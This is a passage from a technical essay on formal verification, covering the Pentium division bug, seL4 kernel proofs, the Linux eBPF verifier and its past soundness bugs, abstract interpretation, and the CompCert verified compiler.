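The quotient is q₀ + q₁/4 + q₂/16 + … . For instance, to divide 1.875 by 1, the circuit can pick the digits 2, −1 and 2, which leave remainders of −0.5, 2 and 0. The quotient is then 2 − 1/4 + 2/16 = 1.875. The digits 2, 0 and −2 give the same result.

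This freedom lets the circuit pick each digit from a rough estimate. It cuts the divisor down to 5 bits and the remainder to 7. The divisor's first bit is always 1, so the circuit uses the other 11 bits to look up the digit in a table of 2,048 entries. On the faulty chips, five entries that should have been 2 were 0.

### What testing could find

Two 64-bit operands can form 2¹²⁸ pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years. The fault doesn't depend on signs or powers of 2, but ignoring those still leaves 2¹⁰⁴ pairs in the common 64-bit format, which would take the same machine more than 600 trillion years.

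Five of the table's 2,048 entries are bad, but Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, calculated that only about one in 9 billion random divisions goes wrong. Errors are this rare because, as Edelman proved, a division can reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it in the table, and only if the divisor has six 1s in a row in places 5 to 10 after the binary point. It also cannot reach one before the ninth step.

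A Pentium doing nothing but random divisions would make an error about every 75 minutes, so tests on finished chips could find this fault. Kaiser ran about 25 billion random divisions and found a few errors. But before a chip exists, engineers can only simulate it, which is much slower. For a later Intel processor, a simulation of the full chip ran at two or three clock cycles a second, while the chip ran at 2.66 billion.

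Hand-picked tests have a different weakness because, as Pratt points out, engineers will not write a test for a table entry they believe is unreachable. Even passing 25 billion random tests would be little evidence against rarer faults. Moore (2015), in *Machines Reasoning About Machines*, mentions a bug that engineers at the chip company Centaur found by formal verification. Only 4 of 2¹⁶⁰ possible tests would have revealed it.

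### A proof for every pair

The proof that SRT division works uses an invariant with two parts, an equation and a bound:

- **Equation:** p/d = q₀ + q₁/4 + … + qₖ₋₁/4ᵏ⁻¹ + (pₖ/d)/4ᵏ
- **Bound:** pₖ lies between −(8/3)d and (8/3)d

Before the first step there are no digits, so the equation reduces to p/d = p₀/d. The bound holds because p is less than 2 and d is at least 1.

The equation holds after each step whatever digit the circuit picks, because the rule for the next remainder rearranges to pₖ/d = qₖ + (pₖ₊₁/d)/4. But the next remainder is 4 times pₖ − qₖd, so it stays within the bound only if the digit puts pₖ − qₖd between −(2/3)d and (2/3)d. The digit 2 is therefore suitable when pₖ is between (4/3)d and (8/3)d, the digit 1 between (1/3)d and (5/3)d, and the digit 0 between −(2/3)d and (2/3)d. The ranges for the negative digits mirror those for the positive ones. Together these ranges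 cover every remainder within the bound, so a suitable digit always exists.

We still have to check that the table supplies one. Each entry has to work for many remainders and divisors, because the circuit uses only their leading bits to look it up. The Pentium also stores the remainder as two numbers that it has not yet added together, which saves the time needed to carry digits. Cutting both numbers short can make the estimated remainder too low by almost 1/4. The entry for an estimated remainder of 23/8 and an estimated divisor of 17/16 therefore covers remainders from 23/8 up to 25/8 and divisors from 17/16 up to 18/16.

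This is one of the five bad entries. Within its range, pₖ/d is more than 23/9, or about 2.56, and the bound keeps it at or below 8/3, so only the digit 2 is suitable. The faulty chips supplied 0, so the next remainder was 4pₖ, which is more than 10d. Later digits cannot correct this, because they can account for a remainder of at most (2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + …)d = 8d/3. Edelman calls it a popular misconception that SRT division can correct any wrong digit.

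If every entry passes this check, the bound holds after every step, by induction. The equation then implies that the sum of the first k digits is within (8/3)/4ᵏ of the true quotient for every p and d, so a few thousand small checks and an induction replace a search through 2¹⁰⁴ pairs. The Pentium takes 34 steps, so the error is at most 1/(3 × 2⁶⁵), which is small enough to round the result correctly.

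Intel blamed the missing entries on a script that failed to copy them into the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* reconstructs the whole table from the transistors and finds 16 missing entries, in a pattern that fits a mathematical mistake better than a copying error. Designers have to lower some of the boundaries between digits by 1/8 to allow for the low estimates, and Intel seems to have also lowered the top boundary, which should have stayed where it was. Pratt had suspected this in 1995.

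Divisions can reach only five of the 16 gaps, because the other digits in the table happen to keep remainders away from the rest. The check above is sound but not complete, since it tests which remainders the bound allows, not which ones occur, and so would reject all 16. Completeness would have made little difference here, because Intel's repair put 2 in every unused entry, which also made the table circuit about a third smaller.

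A proof on paper might not have helped. Bryant (1996) notes in *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit* that a table in a published tutorial on computer arithmetic contained the same basic mistake. Pratt even argues that checking proofs by hand does harm, because it makes engineers feel they don't need a machine-checked proof.

### Automatic methods and their limits

An engineer who has a circuit known to be correct can use a computer to check whether a new circuit always gives the same outputs. The computer searches for an input on which the two circuits' outputs differ. This problem, called circuit equivalence, is coNP-complete. One special case is checking whether a circuit always outputs 1, which is equivalent to checking whether a logical formula is always true.

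Satisfiability solvers search for an input that makes the outputs differ, without trying every input. A solver assigns a trial value to one bit, derives the other values that follow, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. A single contradiction can eliminate a huge number of inputs. Harrison (2008), in *Theorem Proving for Verification*, says that such methods are "often surprisingly good in practice", even though the problem is hard in the worst case.

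Another approach uses binary decision diagrams, which are charts of yes-or-no questions about the input bits, always in the same order, that end in the output 0 or 1. Merging identical parts of a chart keeps it small. For example, a chart that determines whether 64 bits contain an odd number of 1s only has to track whether the count so far is odd, so 127 questions are enough for all 2⁶⁴ inputs. Once the order of the bits is fixed, each function has exactly one reduced diagram, so two circuits are equivalent exactly when their reduced diagrams match.

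Adders have small decision diagrams if the order is well chosen, but Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that the diagrams for multipliers grow exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order. In practice they become unmanageable much beyond 16 bits. Dividers have a similar problem. Unlike the coNP result, Bryant's result concerns particular circuits that engineers routinely build, and it doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. But it applies only to decision diagrams, and other ways of verifying multipliers may avoid the problem. *Divider verification using symbolic computer algebra* (2023) reports that neither decision diagrams nor satisfiability solvers scale to wide multipliers and dividers, while methods that translate gates into polynomials have verified large, highly optimised multipliers automatically.

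Bryant's 1996 paper avoids the limit for division by verifying one stage of the divider. The divider repeats that stage, so the induction covers the rest. His specification was the induction step, which requires that if the remainder satisfies the bound when it enters the stage, the next remainder satisfies it too and equals 4(pₖ − qₖd). The stage had about 1,100 logic gates, and the circuit that expressed the specification had about 4,300. The check took about ten minutes on a workstation of the time. It succeeded with the correct table and failed when he changed the five entries to 0. In a similar calculation, he used the specification without a table to work out every digit that each entry could hold.

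Bryant estimated that such an analysis would take one person about a month and cost at most $20,000. He acknowledged that an error is easier to find once its location is known, and that he had no reliable way to verify the specification circuit. He also based his divider on Coe's model because Intel had published few details, and he left out exponents and rounding.

### Processor verification after 1994

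Intel's competitor AMD was then preparing its K5 processor, which divides by a different method. In 1995, before AMD manufactured the chip, Moore and two colleagues proved that its division algorithm always returns the correctly rounded quotient. A computer checked the proof, which had about 1,200 lemmas. Moore calculates that testing every case on the fastest supercomputer of the early 2010s would have taken about 8 × 10²⁴ years.

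Other machine-checked proofs dealt with SRT division directly. *Modular Verification of SRT Division*, by Shankar, Srivas and Rueß, proved the general theory and verified a particular circuit and its table. Russinoff's *A Mechanically Verified Commercial SRT Divider* verified the hardware description of a divider in a later AMD processor, whereas earlier published proofs had covered only the algorithm.

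Intel first verified the floating-point circuits of its Pentium Pro as a research project, then made such work part of product development. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) is the largest published account. The execution engine carries out the calculations for more than 2,700 kinds of microinstruction, the small operations into which a processor breaks its instructions. The team dropped the usual large programme of random tests for the engine and relied mainly on proofs.

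The main tool was symbolic simulation, which runs a simulated circuit on variables instead of 0s and 1s, so that one run covers many inputs. This was enough to verify most microinstructions. Division again required a step-by-step proof, and people had to write an invariant with about 800 parts for the control logic. The project took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people working at a time. That was comparable to a testing team, perhaps slightly larger.

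Three bugs still reached the first manufactured chips, the fewest for any major part of the design. One was missed because the specification was incomplete, and another was in a circuit the team had not yet verified. The third was in the rules for communication between the execution engine and the memory circuits. The engine followed the rules, but they led to the wrong type of error signal.

*Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) reports that comprehensive verification of execution engines had been standard in virtually all of Intel's Core processor projects for two decades. According to Moore, software at Centaur translated 1.1 million lines of hardware description into logic, and hundreds of machines reran all the proofs every night, so engineers could deal with an error the day after someone introduced it.

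### From the model to the chip

Harrison distinguishes the actual system, a model of its design, a formal specification and the actual requirements. A proof shows only that the model satisfies the specification. It doesn't show that the model matches the chip or that the specification expresses what people need.

Division has an unusually clear specification. The international standard for floating-point arithmetic requires the exact result, rounded to the available precision. But this specification covers only the value the circuit returns, not whether the circuit leaks data. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) found previously unknown potential data leaks in Intel's execution engine, the part of the processor that Intel had verified most thoroughly. A proof about division also doesn't cover the rest of the chip. In 1997 users discovered that one invalid instruction could freeze a Pentium until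 they restarted it.

The model of the circuit has to be checked against the design. AMD wrote a program to translate its hardware descriptions into logic, then compared the translation with its ordinary simulator on hundreds of millions of calculations. A proof about one part of a chip also assumes that the surrounding parts send it only certain signals. Kaivola and colleagues turned every such assumption into an automatic check that ran during simulations of the whole processor, and found that many of the assumptions needed correcting. The proof software could be wrong too. One remedy is to have a small, simple program check the proofs that the larger one finds.

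Even an accurate model of the logic leaves out some of the physics. Some early Intel 386 processors multiplied incorrectly at certain temperatures, voltages and clock speeds, because the layout left too little electrical margin. A model in which every signal is exactly 0 or 1 cannot show such a fault.

Individual chips can also have manufacturing defects, so factories test each one. The Pentium had a built-in circuit that computed a checksum of the division table, which would reveal almost any such defect in the table. The faulty Pentiums passed because their tables matched the design, which contained the error.

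## Running programs nobody has proved correct: seL4 and the Linux eBPF verifier

The Pentium's designers had one circuit to get right, but the designers of an operating system have to allow for programs that other people will write later, some of them faulty or hostile. By Rice's theorem, no tool can correctly sort all programs into harmless and harmful. One alternative, used by the seL4 microkernel, is to restrict what any program can do, as the toy calculator's instruction set protected the factory constant K, and to prove that the restrictions hold. Another is to examine each program before running it and refuse any that cannot be shown to be harmless. Linux does this with eBPF programs, which are small programs that users load into the running kernel.

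### A kernel small enough to verify

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Ordinary programs have fewer privileges and must go through the kernel to do anything that affects other programs, so a bug in the kernel can defeat every protection. Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. At the usual estimate of one to three bugs per thousand lines, they contain thousands of bugs.

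A microkernel contains only what cannot work outside the kernel. File systems, network software and device drivers run as ordinary programs. seL4, a microkernel that Heiser's research group created, has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. It provides threads, separate regions of memory, channels through which programs communicate, and little else.

On 29 July 2009 the group finished a proof that the kernel's C code meets its specification. The proof covered 8,500 lines of C and took 200,000 lines of proof script and 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools. People wrote most of the script by hand, and the Isabelle/HOL proof checker verified every step. The scripts have since grown to well over a million lines.

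Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. A conventional kernel is about a thousand times larger than a microkernel. If its specification were also a thousand times longer, verifying it would take 11 million person-years instead of 11, although dividing the kernel into independent modules would reduce this.

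These figures come from a time when people wrote the proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Proving a security property of a library differs from verifying everything a kernel does, but 11 person-years is no longer a reliable guide to how much work a kernel proof would take.

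### From specification to machine code

The seL4 specification describes an abstract machine with states and operations. The C code describes another machine with the same operations but far more detail. For example, the threads waiting for a message might be a simple list in the specification, but in the C code they are records scattered through memory, each holding the addresses of its neighbours.

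A refinement proof connects the two machines. It defines when a state of the C program represents a state of the specification, and then establishes two facts:

- The initial states of the two machines match.
- If the states match and the C code carries out an operation, the specification allows an operation after which the states match again.

Removing thread B from the queue changes addresses in the records of A and C. The proof has to show that the new records represent the list A, C, and that no other part of the kernel's data has changed. By induction, every run of the C code then corresponds to a run that the specification allows. This is the invariant method from binary search, applied to a pair of machines. The seL4 proof has two stages, with a more detailed design between the specification and the C code.

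Refinement rules out whole classes of bugs. No operation in the specification crashes the kernel or writes past the end of an array, so the C code cannot do either. Heiser notes that nobody can fully prove that the specification matches people's expectations, because those expectations are informal.

The processor runs machine code, which a compiler produces from the C code. The compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably contains bugs, and the C language is ambiguous in places. The seL4 group therefore uses separate tools to prove that the compiled kernel behaves as the C proof assumes. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced this result for 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design. The group had already achieved it for 32-bit Arm processors.

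### Theorems about every user program

A program on seL4 can use an object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, only if it holds a capability for that object. A capability is a token, stored in the kernel's memory, that identifies one object and lists what its holder may do with it. Programs cannot forge capabilities, but they can pass them on with the same rights or fewer if they have a channel to do so.

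The integrity theorem says that if the system's capabilities conform at the start to a policy listing which components may change which objects, no component ever makes a change the policy does not allow. The confidentiality theorem says that if two runs differ only in information a component may not read, the component observes the same thing in both. The kernel also enforces availability, so one component cannot use up another's resources. It never draws on a shared reserve of memory, so a program must supply memory from its own allocation for anything the kernel creates at its request.

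These proofs assume that a user program can do anything the processor permits to unprivileged code. It can change its registers and its own memory in any way, then call the kernel with any request. The processor's memory protection blocks access to everything else, so the proof only has to show that each kind of kernel call respects the policy, whatever its arguments. There are many more cases than the sixteen instructions we checked to prove that no program changes K, and each is far harder, but the reasoning is the same. The result covers every user program without examining its code, including one that an AI agent writes and runs after the system has started.

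As in the proof about K, Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because every program on a correctly configured system has the property. The kernel does not need to solve the halting problem either, because even if a program loops forever, a timer interrupts it and the kernel gives the processor to another program. In MCS, a newer configuration for real-time systems, the designer can limit a network driver to 2 microseconds in every 10, whatever the driver's code does.

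Refinement does not automatically preserve confidentiality. If a specification lets the kernel choose freely which of two threads to run, C code that bases the choice on a secret still meets the specification but leaks the secret. The group therefore had to remove such choices from the specification before proving the theorem.

The theorems also depend on how the designer sets up the system. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, integrity requires that isolated components have no write access to each other, and confidentiality holds between groups of threads called domains, not between any two threads. Each domain runs at fixed times so that its use of the processor reveals nothing. Until June 2026, developers had to fix one timetable for the life of the system. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the verification work, then extended the kernel and its proofs to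 allow several, such as one for startup and another for normal operation.

seL4 can isolate programs from each other, but it does not make them correct. If a car's music player and brake controller run as separate components on seL4, a bug in the music player cannot corrupt the brake controller, but the brake controller can still fail because of its own bugs. In 2021 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited hackers at a conference to take over a drone that ran seL4, and none succeeded.

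### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts of the system that the proofs take for granted. On Arm, about 340 lines of assembly code, written directly as processor instructions, handle entry to and exit from the kernel. Another 1,200 lines start the kernel. The proofs assume that all of this code is correct, that it manages the processor's caches properly, and that the hardware behaves as modelled. They also assume that devices that can write to memory without going through the processor do not overwrite the kernel. The reasoning about the kernel's own memory accesses depends partly on conditions that people identified by hand and could have got wrong.

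The confidentiality theorem covers information that passes through the kernel's memory, but not information that leaks through timing. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that merely accessing memory changes the processor's state. If one program's accesses push another's data out of a shared cache, the second program can detect this because its next read of that data takes longer. The hardware model does not include these delays, so the proof cannot rule out the leak.

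The group has proved different things for different processors. This table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements. Each row applies to particular chips and settings.

| Processor type | C code meets specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| 64-bit Arm | proved | proved | proved, August 2026 | open |
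| 64-bit RISC-V | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | proved | open | open | open |

In June 2026, Proofcraft finished proving that the C code of the MCS configuration meets its specification on RISC-V. It is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm. All these results are for a kernel running on one processor core. Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core.

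Experience since 2009 supports the proofs but also shows that their assumptions matter. The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found verified code that violates the specification, while developers have found defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. Its *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a defect that affected all earlier versions on some 32-bit Arm systems. A program with certain capabilities could crash the kernel by requesting cache maintenance for memory that was no longer in use. Verified configurations were affected too, because the proof had assumed that cache maintenance was safe. For the next release, developers audited the code outside the proofs. The Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks Anthropic for reporting several of the problems they fixed.

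### Screening a program before it runs

The Linux kernel is far too large for a proof like seL4's. Users can add small programs to it while it runs, for jobs such as filtering network traffic or measuring performance. These eBPF programs run inside the kernel, so memory protection does not contain them. *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier* (Yu, 2026) traces them back to packet filters, which the kernel runs on every network packet. The original system checked each access to a packet as the filter ran, and stopped the filter if the access was out of range. Since 2014 Linux has instead examined each eBPF program once, when a user loads it, so that an accepted program can run without most of these checks.

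The verifier, the component that examines programs, first checks the control flow. Every jump must lead to an instruction inside the program, every instruction must be reachable, and no path may run past the end. The verifier then works through the possible paths one instruction at a time, recording whether each register holds a number or an address and which values are possible. At a conditional jump, it follows both branches and uses the condition to narrow the possible values on each. When it reaches an instruction, it can skip the rest of the path if an earlier successful check from that instruction already covers its current record.

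Whenever the program uses memory, the verifier compares the recorded values with the limits of the memory region. Suppose a program asks the kernel to copy data into a buffer that begins 8 bytes before the end of the program's 512-byte stack (its working memory), so the copy can be at most 8 bytes long. In 2014 the verifier tracked only constants, so it rejected the program if the length wasn't a constant, even if the program first checked that it was between 1 and 8. The verifier began to record ranges in 2016 and individual bits in 2017. If a number is between 160 and 175 and the program clears its last four bits, the verifier can conclude that the result is exactly 160.

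Loops need a limit as well. Linux at first rejected every program that jumped backwards. Since 2019 the verifier has followed loops pass by pass, but it rejects a program if it has to process more than a million instructions to check it. A ten-instruction loop with 1,000 passes is well within this limit, but 200,000 passes would exceed it, even though the loop obviously stops. Newer kernels also offer an instruction that ends a loop if it is still running after a quarter of a second, which replaces part of the advance check with a check at run time.

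These limits guarantee that the verifier itself always stops. Its designers intend it to be sound, so it has to reject some safe programs. Here is one, with all numbers non-negative:

```
1  r6 = a number from outside the program
2  if r6 > 8, stop
3  r9 = r6 + 8
4  if r6 > 3, stop
5  read the byte at position r9 of a 12-byte buffer
```

The valid positions are 0 to 11. After line 2, r6 is between 0 and 8, so after line 3, r9 is between 8 and 16. Line 4 narrows r6 to between 0 and 3. Since r9 is always 8 more than r6, it is now between 8 and 11, and the read is safe. But a verifier that keeps a separate range for each register updates only the range for r6 at line 4. It leaves the range for r9 at 8 to 16 and rejects the program because position 16 is outside the buffer.

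If the programmer moves line 4 to just after line 2, the same verifier accepts the program. The two versions compute the same function, so acceptance by this verifier is not a semantic property. In 2024 Linux began to record when one register equals another plus a constant, which is enough to accept the original order. This kind of record would not help if line 3 doubled r6 instead of adding 8, although r9 would then be at most 6 at line 5.

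Ordinary C programs ran into similar problems. Yu gives the example of a program that stores a length as a 32-bit number and checks that it is between 0 and 64. The check tests only the lower half of a 64-bit register. Before 2020 the verifier tracked only the whole register, so it could not use the result of the check, and it rejected the program.

### Errors in the verifier

When Linux accepts an eBPF program, the kernel's safety depends on the verifier being right. The ranges introduced in 2016 contained an error because the verifier kept a single range for both the signed and unsigned readings of a value. A processor can read the same 64 bits as a signed number, which may be negative, or as an unsigned one. The bits that mean −8 when signed mean 2⁶⁴ − 8 when unsigned.

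The eBPF verifier once accepted a program that reads an unknown number and stops if the number, treated as unsigned, is greater than 2⁶⁴ − 1. This test never stops the program, because 2⁶⁴ − 1 is the largest 64-bit unsigned number. The program then stops if the number, treated as signed, is greater than 1. The verifier took a lower bound of 0 from the first test and an upper bound of 1 from the second, so it let the program use the number as a position in memory. But −8 passes both tests, so the program could write to memory 8 bytes before the start of its permitted region. A redesign in 2017 tracked the signed and unsigned ranges separately, and the new verifier rejected the program.

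The redesign made the verifier more complicated. By 2020 it kept four ranges for each register: a signed and an unsigned range for all 64 bits, and another pair for the lower 32. Keeping them consistent eventually took 327 lines of code. In 2026 Eduard Zingerman replaced the four ranges with two arcs on a circle, which reduced the 327 lines to two. On the circle, −1 is next to 0, so the numbers from −8 to 1 form a single arc whether one reads them as signed or unsigned.

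Before Linux adopted the change, CBMC had proved four of the new operations on 64-bit arcs correct: addition, negation, intersection and the test of whether one arc contains another. CBMC checks C code by searching for inputs that violate a specification. Yu proposes running it as part of the kernel's regular tests, and also links to Agni, a research tool that checks whether the verifier's range calculations can leave out a possible value.

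These proofs cover a small part of the verifier. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes a search for bugs that break a program's intended rules without causing a visible failure. In one of its methods, Claude tries to construct an informal proof that the code is correct and looks for the place where the proof fails. Antipov's *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (2026) reports that this method found more than a hundred soundness violations in the eBPF verifier. At least one, present since 2020, could let an ordinary user gain higher privileges. Linux developers have received all the reports and have been releasing fixes. In a comparison on 21 known bugs in other software, the proof method found all 21 when Claude was given the rule that the code broke, while fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, found one.

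Even with a sound verifier, we would still have to trust other components. After the verifier accepts a program, Linux translates it into machine code, and the program then calls functions elsewhere in the kernel. Mohan (2026), in *blitmus*, tested whether changes to memory made by programs running on several processors at once became visible to each other in the order the programs specified. He found errors in a compiler, in the translation to machine code on two types of processor, and in a kernel function. Ordinary functional tests had missed them all. The compiler error produced a wrong result in one in seven runs of a stress test.

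*Adding KASAN support to eBPF* (Lothoré, 2026) describes work to extend the kernel's run-time memory checker to eBPF programs. The checker reserves an eighth of memory for its records and noticeably slows the system. It is a tool for finding errors, and a faulty memory access by a program the verifier had accepted would reveal an error in the verifier or in a later component.

### Abstract interpretation

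The verifier's ranges are an example of abstract interpretation, which the background section illustrated with odd and even numbers. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed the theory in the 1970s. An abstract domain is a collection of descriptions, each of which stands for a set of actual values. We write γ(a) for the set that description a stands for. For example, γ([8, 16]) is the set of nine whole numbers from 8 to 16.

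For each operation in a program, the analysis needs a matching operation on descriptions. For adding ranges of ordinary whole numbers, this is

[a, b] ⊕ [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

The matching operation is sound if it never leaves out a possible result. For addition, this means that whenever x is in γ(p) and y is in γ(q), x + y is in γ(p ⊕ q). Where two branches of a program meet, the analysis needs a description that covers both. If a number is between 0 and 3 on one branch and between 10 and 12 on the other, the joint range is 0 to 12, which includes the impossible values 4 to 9. These extra values can cause false alarms, but they never make the analysis miss an error. If every operation is sound, the whole analysis is sound, by induction on the program's steps. In the 2016 error, a comparison was handled unsoundly because the range 0 to 1 left out −8.

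The theory also lets an analysis handle long loops without following every pass. Suppose a counter i starts at 0 and increases by 1 as long as it is below a billion. At the top of the loop, the analysis computes the ranges [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on. Because the upper bound keeps rising, the analysis replaces it with infinity, a step called widening. The range from 0 to infinity is an invariant, because it includes the starting value and adding 1 never leads out of it. One more round applies the loop's test. Inside the loop i is at most 999,999,999, so at the top it is at most a billion. The analysis has found an exact invariant in a few steps, without help from the programmer.

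Widening is a guess, and a poor guess can be too coarse to prove anything useful. One remedy is to adapt the analysis to a single family of programs. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* describes Astrée, an analyser designed for software that controls aircraft. These programs repeat one main loop for hours, contain no functions that call themselves and never allocate new memory while running. They also contain many digital filters, which smooth a signal by calculating each output from new measurements and the previous two outputs. If an analysis keeps a separate range for each output, the ranges can grow on every pass even though the real values stay within limits. Astrée's developers therefore added a domain that encloses pairs of successive outputs in an ellipse, which does not grow.

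On an early test program, such refinements reduced the number of false alarms from 1,200 to 11. In November 2003 Astrée analysed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, in 80 minutes on a desktop computer. It proved that the program never divides by zero, exceeds the bounds of an array or has any of the other run-time errors Astrée checks for, and it raised no false alarms. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because Astrée does not have to do equally well on every program. An unfamiliar kind of filter in the next aircraft could cause false alarms again until someone added a suitable domain.

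### Finding assertions and checking them

Astrée and the Linux verifier both have to find facts about a program before they can use them. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, compares this task with checking facts that someone else supplies. The paper defines two kinds of procedure, both of which must always stop. An analyser takes a program and returns an assertion about it from some fixed set. A verifier takes a program and an assertion and returns "true" or "don't know".

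They first show that the limit Rice's theorem places on verifiers extends to analysers. If the assertions concern only input-output behaviour and at least one is true of some programs and false of others, no sound analyser can return the strongest true assertion for every program. They then ask whether one can convert either kind of tool into an equally powerful one of the other kind.

Converting an analyser into a verifier is easy. The verifier runs the analyser and checks whether its result implies the assertion. If the set of assertions is finite, a verifier can also be turned into an analyser, which submits each assertion to the verifier and returns the strongest one confirmed. This requires the verifier to be consistent in certain ways. For example, if it confirms two assertions separately, it must also confirm their conjunction whenever the set contains it.

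With infinitely many assertions the conversion can fail. For example, the assertions might be "stops on input 0 within n steps", for each number n, plus one that is true of every program. A verifier only has to run the program for n steps and see whether it stops. An equally powerful analyser would have to return the smallest correct n for every program that stops, and the always-true assertion for every program that doesn't. That would solve the halting problem, so no such analyser can exist.

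Cousot and colleagues state their final theorem for every infinite set of assertions, which is too broad. For the assertions "the program's text is at most n characters long", one can try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the verifier confirms an assertion. This search always ends if the verifier confirms at least one assertion for every program. The running-time example still proves that no conversion works for all infinite sets. But it does not rule out useful analysers, since a sound analyser may return the always-true assertion whenever it cannot find anything better.

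For a single eBPF register, the set of assertions is finite, so the conversion is possible in principle. But there are about 2¹²⁷ unsigned ranges of 64-bit numbers, far too many to try one by one. Finding a good range takes the kind of elaborate code in which the Linux errors occurred, whereas checking a proposed range against each instruction is much simpler. Yu therefore suggests that a program outside the kernel find the invariants and supply them as a certificate, which the kernel would only have to check.

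## Proving a compiler once or checking each output

The division of labour that Yu suggests for Linux also suits compilers. A compiler may have to translate any number of programs into machine code. Its designers can prove once that every translation will be correct, or they can leave the compiler unproved and check each translation. If they do neither, a fault in the compiler can produce machine code that lacks the properties proved for the source code.

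### One theorem about every source program

CompCert is a compiler for a large part of the C language, and it comes with a machine-checked proof. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, gives its main theorem, which holds for every source program S, machine code C and behaviour B:

if CompCert translates S into C without reporting an error, S has behaviour B, and B is not "going wrong", then C has behaviour B

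A behaviour records whether the program stops, runs forever or goes wrong, along with all its input and output. A program goes wrong if it does something the language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array.

Rice's theorem does not rule out proving a compiler correct for all source programs, because the compiler is one program and the source programs are its inputs. CompCert also never has to compare two unrelated programs, because it builds the compiled program from the source program by known steps.

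The theorem has three conditions. If the source program goes wrong, the theorem guarantees nothing about the machine code, so the compiler may delete a division by zero whose result the program never uses. The theorem also covers only successful translations. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, so ordinary testing has to show that CompCert accepts useful programs. Finally, both languages must be deterministic, meaning that a program always does the same thing when given the same inputs. The C standard leaves some choices open, such as the order in which a program evaluates parts of an expression, and CompCert's definition of C fixes them.

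### The simulation argument

CompCert works in 14 passes, with eight intermediate languages between C and machine code. If every pass preserves behaviour, so does the whole chain, and the proof can deal with one pass at a time. Register allocation is a good example. Programs can use any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, so the compiler has to decide which variables can share one. Take this program:

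```
1  x = input
2  y = x + 1
3  z = 2 × y
4  print z
```

The compiler can keep all three variables in a single register r, because the program never needs two of them at once. To prove this correct, we relate the states of the original program to those of the compiled one. The relation requires r to match only the variables whose present values the program may still use, which compiler writers call live. If the input is 5, then after line 2, x is 5 while y and r are both 6. The mismatch between r and x is harmless because no later line reads x, but it would violate a relation that required r to equal every variable assigned to it.

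This relation holds after every step. Before line 3, y and r are both 6, so both programs compute 12, which one stores in z and the other in r. Line 4 then prints the same number in both. In general, an instruction reads only live variables. If these match before the step, both programs compute the same result, and the live variables match again afterwards. By induction, every run of the original program corresponds to a run of the compiled program with the same input and output.

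The seL4 proof matched every step of the C code with a step that the specification allows. CompCert's proof goes in the opposite direction and matches every step of the source program with steps of the compiled one. This is sufficient because the compiled program is deterministic. It has only one behaviour for given inputs, and the proof has matched that behaviour to the source program's. Some compiler passes turn one step into several or remove it. For removed steps, the proof must also show that the compiler cannot remove infinitely many in a row, because otherwise a program that runs forever could become one that stops.

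The development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines written for the Coq proof assistant, 76% of which were proof. On a small set of benchmarks, the compiled programs ran 12% slower on average than those compiled by GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, at its second optimisation level.

### What random testing found

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, examined the theorem's practical value by testing the verified compiler alongside ten others. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs, each of which prints a number computed from the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the numbers. If one compiler's version disagreed with the majority, that compiler probably had a bug. This works only if each test program has a single correct result,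 so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and ensure that no result depended on any of the 52 kinds of choice that the C standard leaves to the compiler.

Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another open-source compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on at least one valid program and silently mistranslated another. One version of GCC compiled a test of whether 1 is greater than 255 into code that returned true.

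Most of the GCC bugs were in the middle of the compiler, where it optimises programs, and the most common cause was a faulty check of whether an optimisation was safe. For example, a compiler can shorten "x = a or x < b" to "x < b" if a is less than b. LLVM applied this rule with a = 0 and b = −3 because it compared the two as unsigned numbers, which turns −3 into a number above 4 billion. Anyone trying to prove this optimisation correct would have to show that a is less than b, and would fail at that step.

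In CompCert, Yang and colleagues found six wrong translations in the front end, the unverified part that read C and simplified it for the verified passes. One made −1 ≤ 0 evaluate to false. Two other failures came from the definition of the PowerPC processor's instructions. One instruction includes a 16-bit number that can't be lower than −32,768, but the definition omitted this limit, and CompCert produced the instruction with −44,432. The proof was valid for the processor as defined, but the assembler, a separate program that turns instructions into bits, rejected the number.

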